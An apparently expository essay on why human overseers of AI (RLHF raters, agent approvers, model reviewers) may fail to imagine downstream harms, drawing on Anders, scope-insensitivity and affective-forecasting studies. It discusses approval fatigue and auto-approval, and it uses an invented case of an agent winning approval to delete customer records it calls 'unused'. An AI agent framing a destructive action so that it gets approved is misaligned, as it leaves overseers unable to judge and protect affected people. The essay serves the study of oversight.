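# When overseers cannot imagine the consequences of the AI systems they supervise

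## What an overseer has to imagine, and how that differs from being informed

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people called overseers rate, approve, review or stop what an AI system does. Companies and lawmakers rely on them because nobody can list in advance everything a capable system should avoid, but a person can often recognise a bad action on seeing it.

Overseers usually judge an action before its effects occur. Someone who lets a program send an email judges the email before the recipient does anything with it. Effects that come after the judgment are the action's downstream consequences, and an overseer can take them into account only by forming some idea of them beforehand.

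An overseer can have every relevant fact about an action and still fail to picture where it will lead. From the outside, this failure looks the same as a lack of information, because in both cases a person clicked "allow" and harm followed. People commonly blame missing information and respond by showing the overseer more of it, but a failure to imagine consequences needs a different remedy.

### Rating, approving, reviewing

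People first oversee a model during its training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers the model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF in three steps. First, evaluators score or compare samples of the model's output; with a chatbot, they might read two replies and pick the better one. Next, engineers train a separate reward model to predict the evaluators' choices, so that it can score outputs that no person has read. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

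Casper and colleagues write a piece of feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x is the output being rated and ε is random noise. The formula has no term for what happens after someone acts on x. When a reply recommends a risky loan, the consequences for the borrower affect the rating only if the evaluator thinks of them. A reward model trained on ratings that ignore these consequences will also ignore them across millions of later replies.

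Once a model becomes an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as email, files and databases to carry out a task, oversight shifts toward its individual actions. The main instrument is the approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse the agent's next action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this pause the most common and simplest safeguard for agents. In the three-tier scheme of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent performs routine, reversible actions, such as reading a file, without asking. It announces medium-risk actions and gives the user a short window, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. It waits for an answer before doing anything high-risk, irreversible or expensive.

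Such a scheme concentrates prompts on the steps where a mistake is hardest to undo. A conventional prompt offers little more than a short description of the next step. The person has to imagine what the step will do, how it will combine with the agent's earlier actions, and who depends on whatever it changes.

Review before release covers the widest range of consequences. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Because they are judging a whole model, the reviewers have to foresee what everyone who uses it will do, including attackers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that Astra, with the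 right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Reviewers cannot learn from a test of that ability who would use it, against whom, or what would stop working as a result.

Reviewers have advantages that a person facing an approval prompt lacks, such as specialists, test results and more than a few seconds to decide. They also face a harder kind of ignorance, because nobody knows some of the facts they would want. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, as something the company is still building towards. It says they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

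### Anders on making and imagining

The idea that people can know what they are doing without being able to picture it is older than AI. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human"), the philosopher Günther Anders (1956) argued that human faculties differ in how much they can hold. In his view, what people can make and do has grown almost without limit, while what they can imagine has grown much less and what they can feel has hardly grown at all. He called the distance between these faculties the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave humans fire.

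Anders's main example was the hydrogen bomb. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) quotes him in English translation: "We can make hydrogen bombs but are insufficiently able to imagine the consequences". He also put rough numbers on the gap, saying that we can murder thousands, imagine perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent of one at most. He accepted some gap, since faculties with different jobs may well need different capacities, but thought it became dangerous when it grew so wide that the faculties no longer dealt with the same object.

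The most useful part of the essay for oversight is Anders's distinction between knowing and grasping. He wrote that nobody can deny that we know what an atomic war would bring, but that we *only* know it. He suspected that people sometimes insist on how much they know so that they need not take in any more. He thought that neither expertise nor rank helped, and that the president could grasp the consequences no better than the miner. He saw the same gap in how we relate to the future, since we can affect people who will live centuries from now but cannot think of them as our descendants.

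This is a philosophical claim, and Anders did not measure anything. He announced in his introduction that he would exaggerate, because some phenomena are invisible until they are enlarged, as under a microscope. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, also lists exaggeration among Anders's methods. The evidence is anecdotal. An interviewer asked a returning bomber pilot what he had been thinking about during his flight, and the pilot replied that he could not get the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator out of his head. He may have been unable to picture the people below, but he may also have preferred not to or, as Anders conceded, have been cynical.

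Anders gave several other causes for the blindness he described. Faith in progress had left people unable to conceive of a bad end. The division of labour kept workers from seeing what their work was for. People also stop taking in whatever they have no power to change. As he put it, what I can't do doesn't concern me. None of these is a limit on imagination as such. The worker who never sees the finished product lacks facts, and the citizen who has stopped paying attention to what he cannot change has a problem of will. Anders treated these causes together because he wanted to explain one enormous failure and did not need to distinguish them to do so.

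Anders's readers still disagree over which cause matters. Dawsey worries that blaming a failure built into every human being, whatever their class, draws attention away from capitalism and the interests that shape technology. Robert Bellafiore, who applied the gap to AI in the magazine Compact in 2026, sees it as an ordinary limit on human capacity and not a moral fault. If he is right, blaming overseers or paying them differently will not help much. Bellafiore and *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019) both adopt Anders's remedy of a larger moral imagination. Anders recommended "moral stretching exercises", but he did not know whether they could work and thought it impossible to give concrete instructions for them.

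### Five reasons for one bad approval

"Cannot imagine" needs a more definite meaning before any of this can be tested on overseers. It covers at least three failures, which Arthur C. Clarke's phrase "failure of imagination" is too loose to separate. An overseer may never think of a consequence. They may think of it but not work out that this action leads to it. Or they may see the consequence and know its size, yet judge as if the size made no difference. Missing facts and a lack of attention or will are two rival explanations that don't involve imagination.

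In an invented case, a company that sells household appliances asks an agent to cut its database costs. The agent finds 40,000 customer records that nobody has opened for two years, describes them as "unused", and asks an operations manager for permission to delete them. The manager clicks "allow". Those customers include 3,000 people who own a certain gas heater. If the heater later turns out to be faulty, they will not get the recall letter because their records are gone.

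Perhaps she lacked facts. The prompt showed her a command and the word "unused", with nothing about heaters or the other systems that read the table. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives good evidence that this happens. It draws on 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the problem was a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code the script contains.

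Or perhaps she had all the facts on her screen but did not read them, because this was her sixtieth prompt of the morning. She may have read them and not cared, because her bonus depends on the storage bill and another department handles recalls. Inattention is also well documented. In 80 of the same reports, users had approved actions automatically, some by switching on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything. They accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. (Some reports must involve both problems, since 80 and 31 add up to more than 105.) According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents rely on users to enforce permissions, which creates a high risk of fatigue, and fatigued users are more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much. Often the only alternative offered is to have a language model approve actions.

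Now suppose the manager has enough time and is conscientious, so neither rival explanation applies. Her screen lists the contents of each record, including the products each customer bought, with a count for every product. It also shows that a nightly job copies addresses from this table into the mailing system, and that the company's backups last 30 days. She has run a product recall herself, so she knows that recall letters go out from the mailing system.

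She could still fail to think of the consequence. The word "unused" makes her wonder whether any of these customers will want to log in again, or whether the marketing team will complain, but she never thinks of recalls. If a colleague asked "what about recalls?", she would refuse at once. That quick refusal is characteristic of this failure, because it shows that she already had the knowledge she needed and nothing had prompted her to use it.

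Suppose instead that she does think of recalls. She reassures herself that the letters come from the mailing system, which the agent isn't touching, and that there are backups. Both thoughts are true, but she doesn't combine them with the nightly copy and the 30-day limit, so she misses that no addresses would be left anywhere for a recall three months from now. This is a failure to trace the consequence. A cue would not help, because she has already thought of recalls. She needs a person or tool to connect the steps.

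Or she follows the chain to its end. She understands that 3,000 households with a possibly dangerous heater would hear nothing, weighs this against the storage bill, and approves. But she fails to grasp the scale, and feels only the same mild unease she would have felt about 30 households. A single decision isn't enough to reveal this failure, since some savings may be large enough to justify some risk. It shows only if her judgment stays the same when the number of households changes. It is also much less obvious how to help her than in the other cases, since she already has the right number.

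Casper and colleagues draw related distinctions among evaluators in RLHF. Some see only part of the situation, some make mistakes because they lack time, attention or care, and some give poor feedback on hard tasks "even given perfect information and extended time". Failures of imagination would belong in the last group, but so would many other failures. One study they cite there, by Saunders and colleagues, found that people missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries despite having unlimited time to look. This shows that facts and time are sometimes not enough. But because the errors were already in the text, the study didn't test whether people can picture events that have not happened yet.

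### Holding the facts constant

Reports and reviews support the rival explanations, so anyone who blames imagination needs to provide evidence. One kind of experiment could supply it. A researcher would write down every fact that bears on a decision like the manager's and give all of those facts to two randomly chosen groups of overseers. One group would also get help picturing the outcome, and the researcher would then compare the two groups' decisions.

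The help might be a question ("who could need these records in a year's time?"), a sentence that connects the nightly copy to the recall letters, or a short description of one household that never got its letter. Members of the other group must be able to work out everything in it from their own screens. It must not include a verdict such as "this deletion breaks company policy", which would be a new fact. Hossain and colleagues built an approval experiment on this principle, in which two of the screens held the same information and differed only in how they organised it. The researcher also has to mix in harmless requests, because help that frightens people into refusing everything would also reduce the number of harmful approvals, and that reduction could easily be mistaken for foresight.

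If the group with help refuses more of the harmful deletions and still allows the harmless ones, missing facts cannot explain the difference, because both groups had the facts. A question alone can help overseers who did not think of a consequence, but not those who could not trace it. If a sentence connecting the facts helps where the question did not, the overseers had trouble tracing the consequence. To test for scale, the researcher would vary the number of households and see whether help makes decisions respond to that number.

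Inattention is harder to rule out than missing facts. A sentence that joins four facts also saves the reader the effort of joining them, and a tired manager might have done it alone with ten more minutes. Casper and colleagues similarly observe that limits on time or care can, in effect, leave an evaluator with partial information even when all of it is available. A careful version of the experiment would therefore give people ample time and check afterwards what they had read and understood. Without those precautions, a positive result rules out missing facts but not inattention. A null result is also ambiguous, because the overseers may have pictured the outcome and not minded it, or the help may have been bad.

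Few studies come close to this design. Comparing a bare approval prompt with a detailed one changes the facts people are given, which is often what researchers want to study. Showing evaluators how a piece of advice turned out also changes the facts, since the outcome is itself a fact, and probably the most valuable one available. Psychologists have held the facts constant in experiments on scale and on predicting feelings, but the participants were not overseeing anything. An institution that tells all its members to think harder about harm has no comparison group.

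This difference matters for what designers and regulators do next. Greater transparency, meaning showing overseers more of what a system did and why, supplies missing facts. It does not give the manager the idea of a recall, connect the steps for her, or make her treat 3,000 as more serious than 30, and a longer screen makes inattention more likely. More visibility can also do harm. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues on an interface that helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also raised their false confidence. Conversely, if the manager saw only a command and the word "unused", training her in foresight would not help, because the next prompt would be just as uninformative.

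## The seabird survey: do judgments grow with the number harmed?

The best-known test of whether people grasp scale is a survey about birds dying in oil. In May and June 1991, 1,205 shoppers filled in the questionnaire at two malls in Georgia, one in suburban Atlanta and the other in Gainesville (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*).

The birds were migratory waterfowl, not seabirds, and they landed in open ponds of waste oil along the Central Flyway, one of the main migration routes across the United States. The researchers surveyed people in Georgia because it lies outside that route, so few respondents would have watched or hunted these birds. They wanted to measure the value people place on things they never use. That value has no market price, so economists estimate it by contingent valuation, which means asking people what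 they would pay in an imagined situation.

Exxon paid for the survey. Its tanker *Exxon Valdez* had run aground in Alaska in 1989, and the company expected the authorities to use contingent valuation to put a price on the damage, so it stood to benefit from a result that discredited the method. William Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass an easy test and that the answers surprised him.

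Each respondent read one of three versions, which differed only in how many birds died each year. All three described a proposed rule requiring owners to cover the ponds with wire netting, which would raise the price of oil products and most other goods. After a reminder to think about their income and expenses, respondents wrote down the most their household "would agree to pay each year in higher prices" to prevent the deaths.

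| Birds saved per year | Share of the flyway's 8.5 million birds, as worded | Mean answer | Median answer | Mean per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

These figures rest on about 285 answers per version. The researchers had set aside 29 percent of the total, mostly because people gave no figure or wrote zero as a protest (for example, because they thought the oil companies should pay). The remaining answers ranged from nothing to $1,550, and with that much spread a small real difference is easy to miss. When the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and whether the respondent hunted waterfowl, the better-fitting of their two models gave means of $59, $59 and $71. They calculated that they would have needed at least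 twice as many respondents for that gap to be statistically significant. So the survey doesn't rule out an effect, and it suggests that a hundredfold increase in birds raised the answers by perhaps a fifth, or by half in the model that fitted less well.

### Why the answers barely moved

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues thought that the question made people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. In their account, people turn the strength of their feeling about that bird into a sum of money. The number of birds isn't part of the picture, so it hardly affects the sum. If this is right, the shoppers knew how many birds were at stake but could picture the harm to only one at a time.

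Kahneman had also proposed, with the economist Jack Knetsch, that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of having contributed to a worthy cause. Saving 2,000 birds may give them that feeling just as much as saving 200,000. They could then offer the same amount for both even if they had no trouble imagining the larger number. Both explanations predict that offers will barely change with the number of birds, so the survey results can't show which one is right.

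Limited budgets only partly explain why offers did not rise in proportion to the number of birds. Someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 a year for 200,000 at the same rate, and few households could afford that. But half the respondents offered $25 or less, and most of them could have offered $50. In *Contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993) complained instead that respondents tend to ignore their budgets.

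The questionnaire itself is a more plausible explanation. In early trials, many participants estimated what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. Netting a pond costs the same however many birds land on it, so anyone who reasoned this way would rightly give the same answer to all three versions. The researchers added a sentence in bold type to discourage this, but nobody knows how well it worked. The percentages may also have misled participants, because anyone who relied on "much less than 1 percent" and "less than 1 percent" would see little difference between two numbers that differed by a factor of ten.

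In the trials, several participants were worried that children might fall into the ponds when they named a price. The researchers then added that the ponds were in remote, sparsely populated areas. Those participants could imagine a consequence, but it wasn't the one the question was about.

In 1993 the researchers favoured a plainer explanation for the bird results, that people struggle to put a meaningful value on such a small change in a population. They used emotion to explain only their companion experiment on oil spills, in which respondents would pay no more to limit the damage from all spills than from small ones alone. They suggested that a minor spill might provoke as much outrage as a major one. But they had chosen the ponds partly because the subject was less emotional than a spill, and the answers varied about as little with the scale of the harm. This is weak evidence against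 any account that relies on strong feeling.

### What the economists found

The bird survey influenced a panel of experts convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. In 1993 the panel recommended that any survey used to claim this kind of damage should pass a "scope test", in which separate groups shown different amounts of harm must give different answers.

Many surveys do pass tests of sensitivity to scope. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) disputes the critics' central claim that respondents are inherently unresponsive to what they are asked to value. Two large surveys from 1994, which used face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids, had produced strong evidence against that claim. Defenders of the method argued that the famous failures came from vague descriptions of the goods and weak design. *Investigating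 Insensitivity to Scope* (Powe and Bateman, 2004), which supports them on one point, compared what people would pay to protect all or only part of a threatened wetland. The evidence was mixed, but sensitivity to the size of the area was highly significant once the analysis allowed for how realistic respondents thought each scheme was. People who doubt that a plan for the whole wetland would work have a good reason not to pay more for it.

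Kevin Boyle, one of the bird researchers, was less confident in 2010, writing that detecting a response to scope was still difficult. Economists and psychologists also disagree partly because they hold the answers to different standards. For economists, a survey passes the scope test if the larger harm gets a reliably larger answer, so $80 for 2,000 birds and $100 for 200,000 would be enough in a big sample. A psychologist would say the same figures show that the second group hardly noticed the extra 198,000 birds.

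It also isn't obvious that answers should rise in proportion to the number harmed. Economists generally expect each additional unit of a good to be worth less than the one before, and a person may reasonably care more about whether a species survives than about how many ducks there are. These reasons are much harder to defend when those harmed are people.

### Counting lives

In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people valued saving a life less when it was part of a larger tragedy. This is usually called psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses, since a candle makes a big difference in a dark room and almost none in a bright one. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) illustrate it with two appeals. In one, only one woman is in danger and a donation could save her. In the other, the same donation would save her, but 87 other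 people are also in danger. Västfjäll and colleagues expect people to donate less to her in the second case.

A curve that keeps rising but flattens out, which mathematicians call concave, describes the pattern. Suppose that the felt value of saving N lives is

v(N) = N^a

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If a were 1, every life would count equally. Take a = ½ purely as an example, so that the value is the square root of the number. The first life saved is then worth 1. The 88th adds √88 − √87, or about 0.05, which is roughly a nineteenth as much. On the same curve, 3,000 households that miss a recall letter about their gas heater would weigh ten times as much as 30 households, although there are a hundred times as many.

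Measured answers can grow even less than that with the number of people harmed. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people to imagine being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of 12 flood-protection projects. For a project that would save one person in the UK, they allotted £13,175 on average. For one that would save five people, they allotted £2,972 per person, or about £14,900 in total, which is 13 percent more. For 10,812 people, they allotted about £7 per person.

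The £100,000 ceiling exaggerates the last figure, since nobody could give that group more than about £9 a head. But it does not explain the drop between one life and five, where only two or three of the 25 participants gave the maximum. Another objection is that the participants did not know what flood protection costs and had been told not to spend money unnecessarily. Some may have supposed, like the shoppers who priced the netting, that a flood wall costs much the same whether one person lives behind it or five.

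The same people then lay in a brain scanner and read 200 short "headlines" about real events, each giving a number of people at risk, a country and a cause. Two seconds later the word "ALIVE" or "DEAD" appeared. They also read 100 similar messages about losing credits in a lottery, mixed in with the headlines. When more credits were at stake, activity rose in visual areas and in a region at the front of the brain. When more British lives were at stake, activity fell in many regions and did not rise in any. For lives abroad, activity in many regions was low for one person, higher for intermediate numbers and low again above 500.

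Several results from the same experiment don't fit the idea that compassion collapses as the number of victims grows. The money people allotted rose with the number of lives, if slowly, while their brain responses fell. After the scan, they rated headlines as more negative when more people were affected. Once they had learned the outcome, the difference between their responses to deaths and to survivals grew with the number of victims in all three regions the researchers had chosen in advance. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler suggest that people may be unable to take the perspective of very large groups or to picture them. That is close to Kahneman's idea, but a scan cannot show what somebody is picturing, and nobody in the scanner had a decision to make.

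An earlier scanning experiment suggests the same conclusion and has the same weakness. Ye, Heldmann and colleagues (2020), in *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, played 20 stories in the style of radio news to 21 listeners. A brain region linked to taking another person's perspective was more active for stories about one person than for stories about many, even when the events were emotionally neutral. The listeners only had to follow the stories, so the result is weak evidence of how they would have judged the events.

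### Pandas and single victims

If people respond to an image and not to a number, a more vivid image might make them even less sensitive to the number. Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this in 2004 by asking people what they would donate to save either one panda or four. *Frozen by stress* (Li, Liu and Li, 2019) reports that participants who saw the pandas as plain dots offered significantly more for four than for one. When the presentation was more emotional, with photographs of the animals, people offered about the same for four as for one. Both groups knew how many pandas there were, but seeing the animals seems to have removed the sensitivity to number that people showed with dots.

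A bolder claim is that concern falls as victims are added, rather than just levelling off, so one victim with a name and a face moves people more than several do. Västfjäll and Slovic's team asked 208 Swedish students how much they would give to a hungry girl called Rokia, to a boy called Moussa, or to both. The students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the two together. With real money, the averages were closer, at 24.5 and 21.5 kronor, and the difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test.

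Larger experiments have mostly failed to find this single-victim effect. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, pointed out that an often-cited earlier experiment varied more than the number of victims. Its appeal for one child included a photograph, a story and an explanation of how the money would help, while its appeal for millions used bullet points without any of these. Hart and his colleagues wrote more closely matched appeals about one struggling single mother, five of them, or millions. In two studies with 924 and 1,085 participants, they found no significant difference between the individual and the group.

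*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) tested the related idea that identifying a victim raises donations. Daniel Västfjäll had led the study of Rokia and Moussa. Across five studies with 7,996 participants, a picture or a personal story often made people feel more but did not make them offer more. In one study, the more personal appeal brought in less.

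So there is little reason to expect an overseer to care less about a thousand victims than about one. Whether the overseer would care more about the thousand is a separate question. In Hart's experiments, people who read about millions of women were no more generous than people who read about one. This may reflect insensitivity to scale, but it may also be sensible, because a $13 gift buys the same amount of help however many people need it. Charity appeals are therefore a poor test of whether people grasp scale. The bird survey, the pandas and the imaginary minister are better tests because the number of lives saved did change in them.

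### Seeing two sizes side by side

Each shopper in Georgia saw one number and had nothing to compare it with. Psychologists call this separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, the same person sees two or more numbers together, and the results are often very different. Moche and colleagues note that the preference for a single victim appears mostly in separate evaluation. People who are shown one victim and eight victims together usually prefer to help the eight.

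A likely reason is that a number such as 2,000 is hard to judge alone. Most people don't know whether 2,000 dead waterfowl is a bad year or a good one, so they fall back on how they feel about dead waterfowl. If they also see the figure 200,000, they can compare the two. Boyle defended the shoppers on similar grounds, writing that people in a market can see the alternatives they are choosing between, so a test with separate groups requires more rigour than buyers ever need.

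Hsee and his colleagues found a way to get some of the benefit without a second case. Their method, "unit asking", is to ask people about one person before asking about the group. In the first of Moche's studies, 984 Americans imagined being asked to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Those who first said what they would give to one child offered about $90 for the 20, though the extra question gave them no new facts about the children. People asked only about the 20 offered $47.

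It is less clear that they had grasped the scale any better. A person who has just offered $10 for one child may offer more for 20 to avoid looking inconsistent. Offers can also rise without keeping pace with the number. In Hsee's own results, people more consistently valued many lives above one, but they still did not value 20 children at 20 times one child. Sensitivity can also return in an unwelcome way. In another experiment that Moche and colleagues describe, prompting people to deliberate reduced what they gave to a single identified victim and did not increase what they gave to many.

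Comparison doesn't always work, either. Li and colleagues asked 248 people for the most they would pay for five Beatles CDs and for ten. People with low stress said $48 for five and $59 for ten. People who reported a lot of stress said $56 and $58, although they had priced both bundles. The study was correlational, and pricing CDs is very different from valuing human lives, but the result suggests that tired or anxious people may not use a comparison even when they have one. The imaginary ministers also saw all their projects, large and small, and still gave five people hardly more than one.

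### Grading AI harms one at a time

People who grade the severity of harms caused by AI often see one case at a time, as the survey respondents in the mall did. Suppose a reviewer grades incidents from 1 to 5. On Monday she reads about a deletion that left 30 households without a recall letter, and grades it 3. On Thursday she reads a similar report about 3,000 households. Nothing on her screen reminds her of Monday's case, and both reports make her picture the same thing, a family with a faulty heater. The research on birds and lives suggests that she could easily choose 3 again.

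Applying these results to reviewers is an inference. The people in these experiments were shoppers, students and online volunteers, and most of them were saying what they would pay, which is an unreliable measure. In another experiment by the bird researchers, 34 percent of respondents said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000, but only 4 percent named a sum above $1,000 when asked for their maximum. A trained reviewer has written criteria and, after a few hundred reports, many remembered cases for comparison. A five-point scale is also meant to compress differences in harm. If each point stands for a tenfold increase, a reviewer who correctly grasps the difference between 30 households and 3,000 should add only two points.

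An organisation could easily test whether its own reviewers' grades rise with the number harmed. It would give two groups the same incident report, with 30 households harmed in one version and 3,000 in the other, and compare the grades. A third group would grade both versions together. If the two versions got different grades only from the third group, reviewers would need comparisons rather than more information about each case. The organisation could then print two old cases with agreed grades beside every new report, one much smaller and one much larger. It could also borrow from unit asking and have the reviewer grade the harm to one household first. Or the reviewer could judge only how bad the harm is for each person and a formula could multiply that by the number of people, though this works only for harms that somebody can count.

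The panda result is a reason for caution about the most natural remedy, making the harm vivid. A photograph or short account of one family that never got its letter might well help a manager who had not thought of recalls. But it doesn't show her how many such families there are, and it may leave her less responsive to the number than a row of dots would. A designer using such a story should put the count next to it, along with a smaller case for comparison.

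## The speed-dating experiment: how well people predict feelings about future events

An overseer who thinks of the family with the faulty heater still has to judge how bad a missed recall letter would be for them. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied a related skill called affective forecasting, or predicting how one will feel about a future event. They can score these predictions by waiting for the event and then asking people how they feel.

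In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) compared two ways of predicting how much one will enjoy a future event. They sent undergraduate women on five-minute speed dates and asked each woman beforehand how much she would enjoy hers. Some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile with his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and food. Others saw only another woman's rating of her own date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Predicting one's reaction from the report of someone who has already had the experience is called surrogation.

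The other woman's rating cut the average gap between predicted and actual enjoyment by 49 percent compared with the profile, according to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009). But National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that after their dates, 75 percent of the women thought the profile would have given them the better prediction for that date, and 84 percent thought so for a future date with someone else.

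The paper's abstract reports 25 participants, while press accounts mention 33 women. Both figures are probably right. The Harvard Crimson's *Psych Study Investigates Predictors of Happiness* says that the ratings came from women who had just dated the same man. There were eight men, and the first woman to meet each one would have had no earlier rating to use, which leaves 25 women for the comparison. With about a dozen women in each group, the 49 percent is a rough estimate.

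The design also favoured the rating. After making her prediction, each woman received the other kind of information, so all of them had seen the rating before they met the man. If hearing that someone else enjoyed a date makes people enjoy it more, the rating partly caused the result it predicted. Another woman's rating also gives some idea of whether a man is good company, which a photograph and a list of favourites don't reveal. The women with the profile may have predicted badly because they lacked the most useful fact, rather than because they failed to imagine the date.

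The second experiment is better evidence about imagination. Eighty-eight students each wrote a story. They thought another student would use it to sort them into one of three personality types, from a flattering type A to an insulting type C. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each label. The others read only how one earlier student had felt on being labelled C. Everyone was then told they were type C, which supposedly included people whose partners tend to leave them for someone more suitable. The students who had relied on a stranger's reaction made prediction errors 63 percent smaller than those of the students who had read the descriptions.

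According to Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?*, the first group had a complete written copy of the feedback. They knew exactly what they might hear and still misjudged how it would make them feel. But only the other group knew how somebody had actually reacted.

### Imagining a year on dialysis

Outside a laboratory, people usually have both a description and another person's report. A patient who hears how others have coped with an illness also knows what the illness is, and an overseer can read about an earlier incident as well as the request in front of her. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) tested what people do when they have both kinds of information.

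In the first study, 591 people, nearly all of them students, imagined a doctor telling them that they had a chronic illness. They then predicted how happy they would be after living with it for a year, on a scale from 1 to 9. One group read a description of kidney disease and the many hours of dialysis it would require. A second group read only that ten people who had lived with the condition for at least a year rated their happiness at 6.5 on average. A third group read both. The 6.5 was a real figure from kidney patients, only slightly below the students' own average of 6.8.

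Students who read only the description predicted a happiness of 3.83. Those who also read the patients' rating predicted 4.36, which closed about 20 percent of the gap between 3.83 and 6.5. Students who had only the rating predicted 5.69, which closed about 70 percent of the gap. The rating helped much less when students also had an illness to picture.

Walsh and Ayton then varied the rating. They also invented a disease, "piciloma", so that nobody would have existing ideas about it.

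| Illness | Patients' average happiness, as told to students | Prediction from the rating alone | Prediction from the rating and a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 6.5 (real) | 5.69 | 4.36 |
| Kidney disease | 2.5 (made up) | 3.20 | 3.36 |
| Piciloma | 3 (made up) | 3.95 | 4.59 |
| Piciloma | 5 (made up) | 4.78 | 5.01 |
| Piciloma | 7 (made up) | 5.85 | 5.42 |

For piciloma, raising the rating from 3 to 7 raised students' predictions by 1.9 points when they had only the rating, but by 0.8 points when they also had a list of symptoms. Students trusted the rating no more when Walsh and Ayton said it came from 1,000 patients than when they said it came from ten. Students expected to be happier than unhappy patients but less happy than happy ones.

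None of the students fell ill, so these studies cannot show how any of them would have felt. Comparing them with the patients assumes that they would have adapted in the same way. The 6.5 came from only ten people, and someone who has spent a year on dialysis may mean something different by "6.5" than a healthy student does.

An overseer's position is most like the third group's, because she will nearly always see the request itself. If her screen also showed how an earlier decision of the same kind had affected someone, Walsh and Ayton's results suggest that she would use that report but give it too little weight.

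### Why people expect to feel worse than they do

The students' gloomy view of dialysis is an example of the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly an event will affect one's feelings and for how long. Researchers have found it in predictions about failed driving tests, lost elections and the end of relationships. It applies to good events too, such as winning a football match.

*Using emotion to guide decisions* (Carlson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why people mispredict their feelings. People focus on the central part of an event and overlook the rest. Someone looking forward to a holiday pictures the sunset over the beach but not the sunburn or the wet, sandy clothes. People also don't anticipate how quickly they will get used to things. A student imagining dialysis may picture only the machine, leaving out the hours a patient spends with friends, and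 may picture the first week instead of the fiftieth.

For illness, neglect of adaptation seems to matter more. Walsh and Ayton cite a 2005 comparison by Peter Ubel and colleagues, in which exercises that made people think about other parts of their lives had limited effect, but exercises that drew attention to adaptation reduced the bias.

A narrow focus probably also explains the results of an experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson, which Walsh and Ayton describe. Participants knew that they would receive a prize and then do a tedious task. Those who learned what the prize was predicted their feelings badly, apparently because they imagined getting the prize and didn't allow for the task. Those who learned only how an earlier participant had felt made accurate predictions. Like the manager who approved the deletion, the first group knew something relevant but didn't use it.

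Linda Levine, one of Carlson's co-authors, and other colleagues had argued earlier that much of the impact bias comes from the way researchers ask their questions. For example, researchers might ask people before an election how happy they will be "in general" if their candidate loses. The election is on people's minds, so they describe how they will feel about the loss. After the election, the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the result, and people describe their whole lives, in which the election is a small part. The second answer will be milder even if people predicted their feelings about the loss perfectly.

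Timothy Wilson and Gilbert defended their finding in a 2013 reply titled *The impact bias is alive and well*. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, still described the bias as debated. They found a fairly large average error, about 0.7 standard deviations, across 48 studies. But they had selected studies that asked about happiness in general, the kind of question Levine criticised, so their figure can't settle the dispute.

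Both sides may be partly right, because a feeling can be strong without being frequent. Carlson and colleagues asked 178 final-year medical students to predict how happy they would be on one evening in the week after they learned where they would train as doctors. The students predicted how intense their happiness would be more accurately than how often they would feel it or how much of the day they would spend in a happy mood. People may know how strongly they will feel when they think about an event, but overestimate how often they will think about it.

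### Forecasts in everyday life

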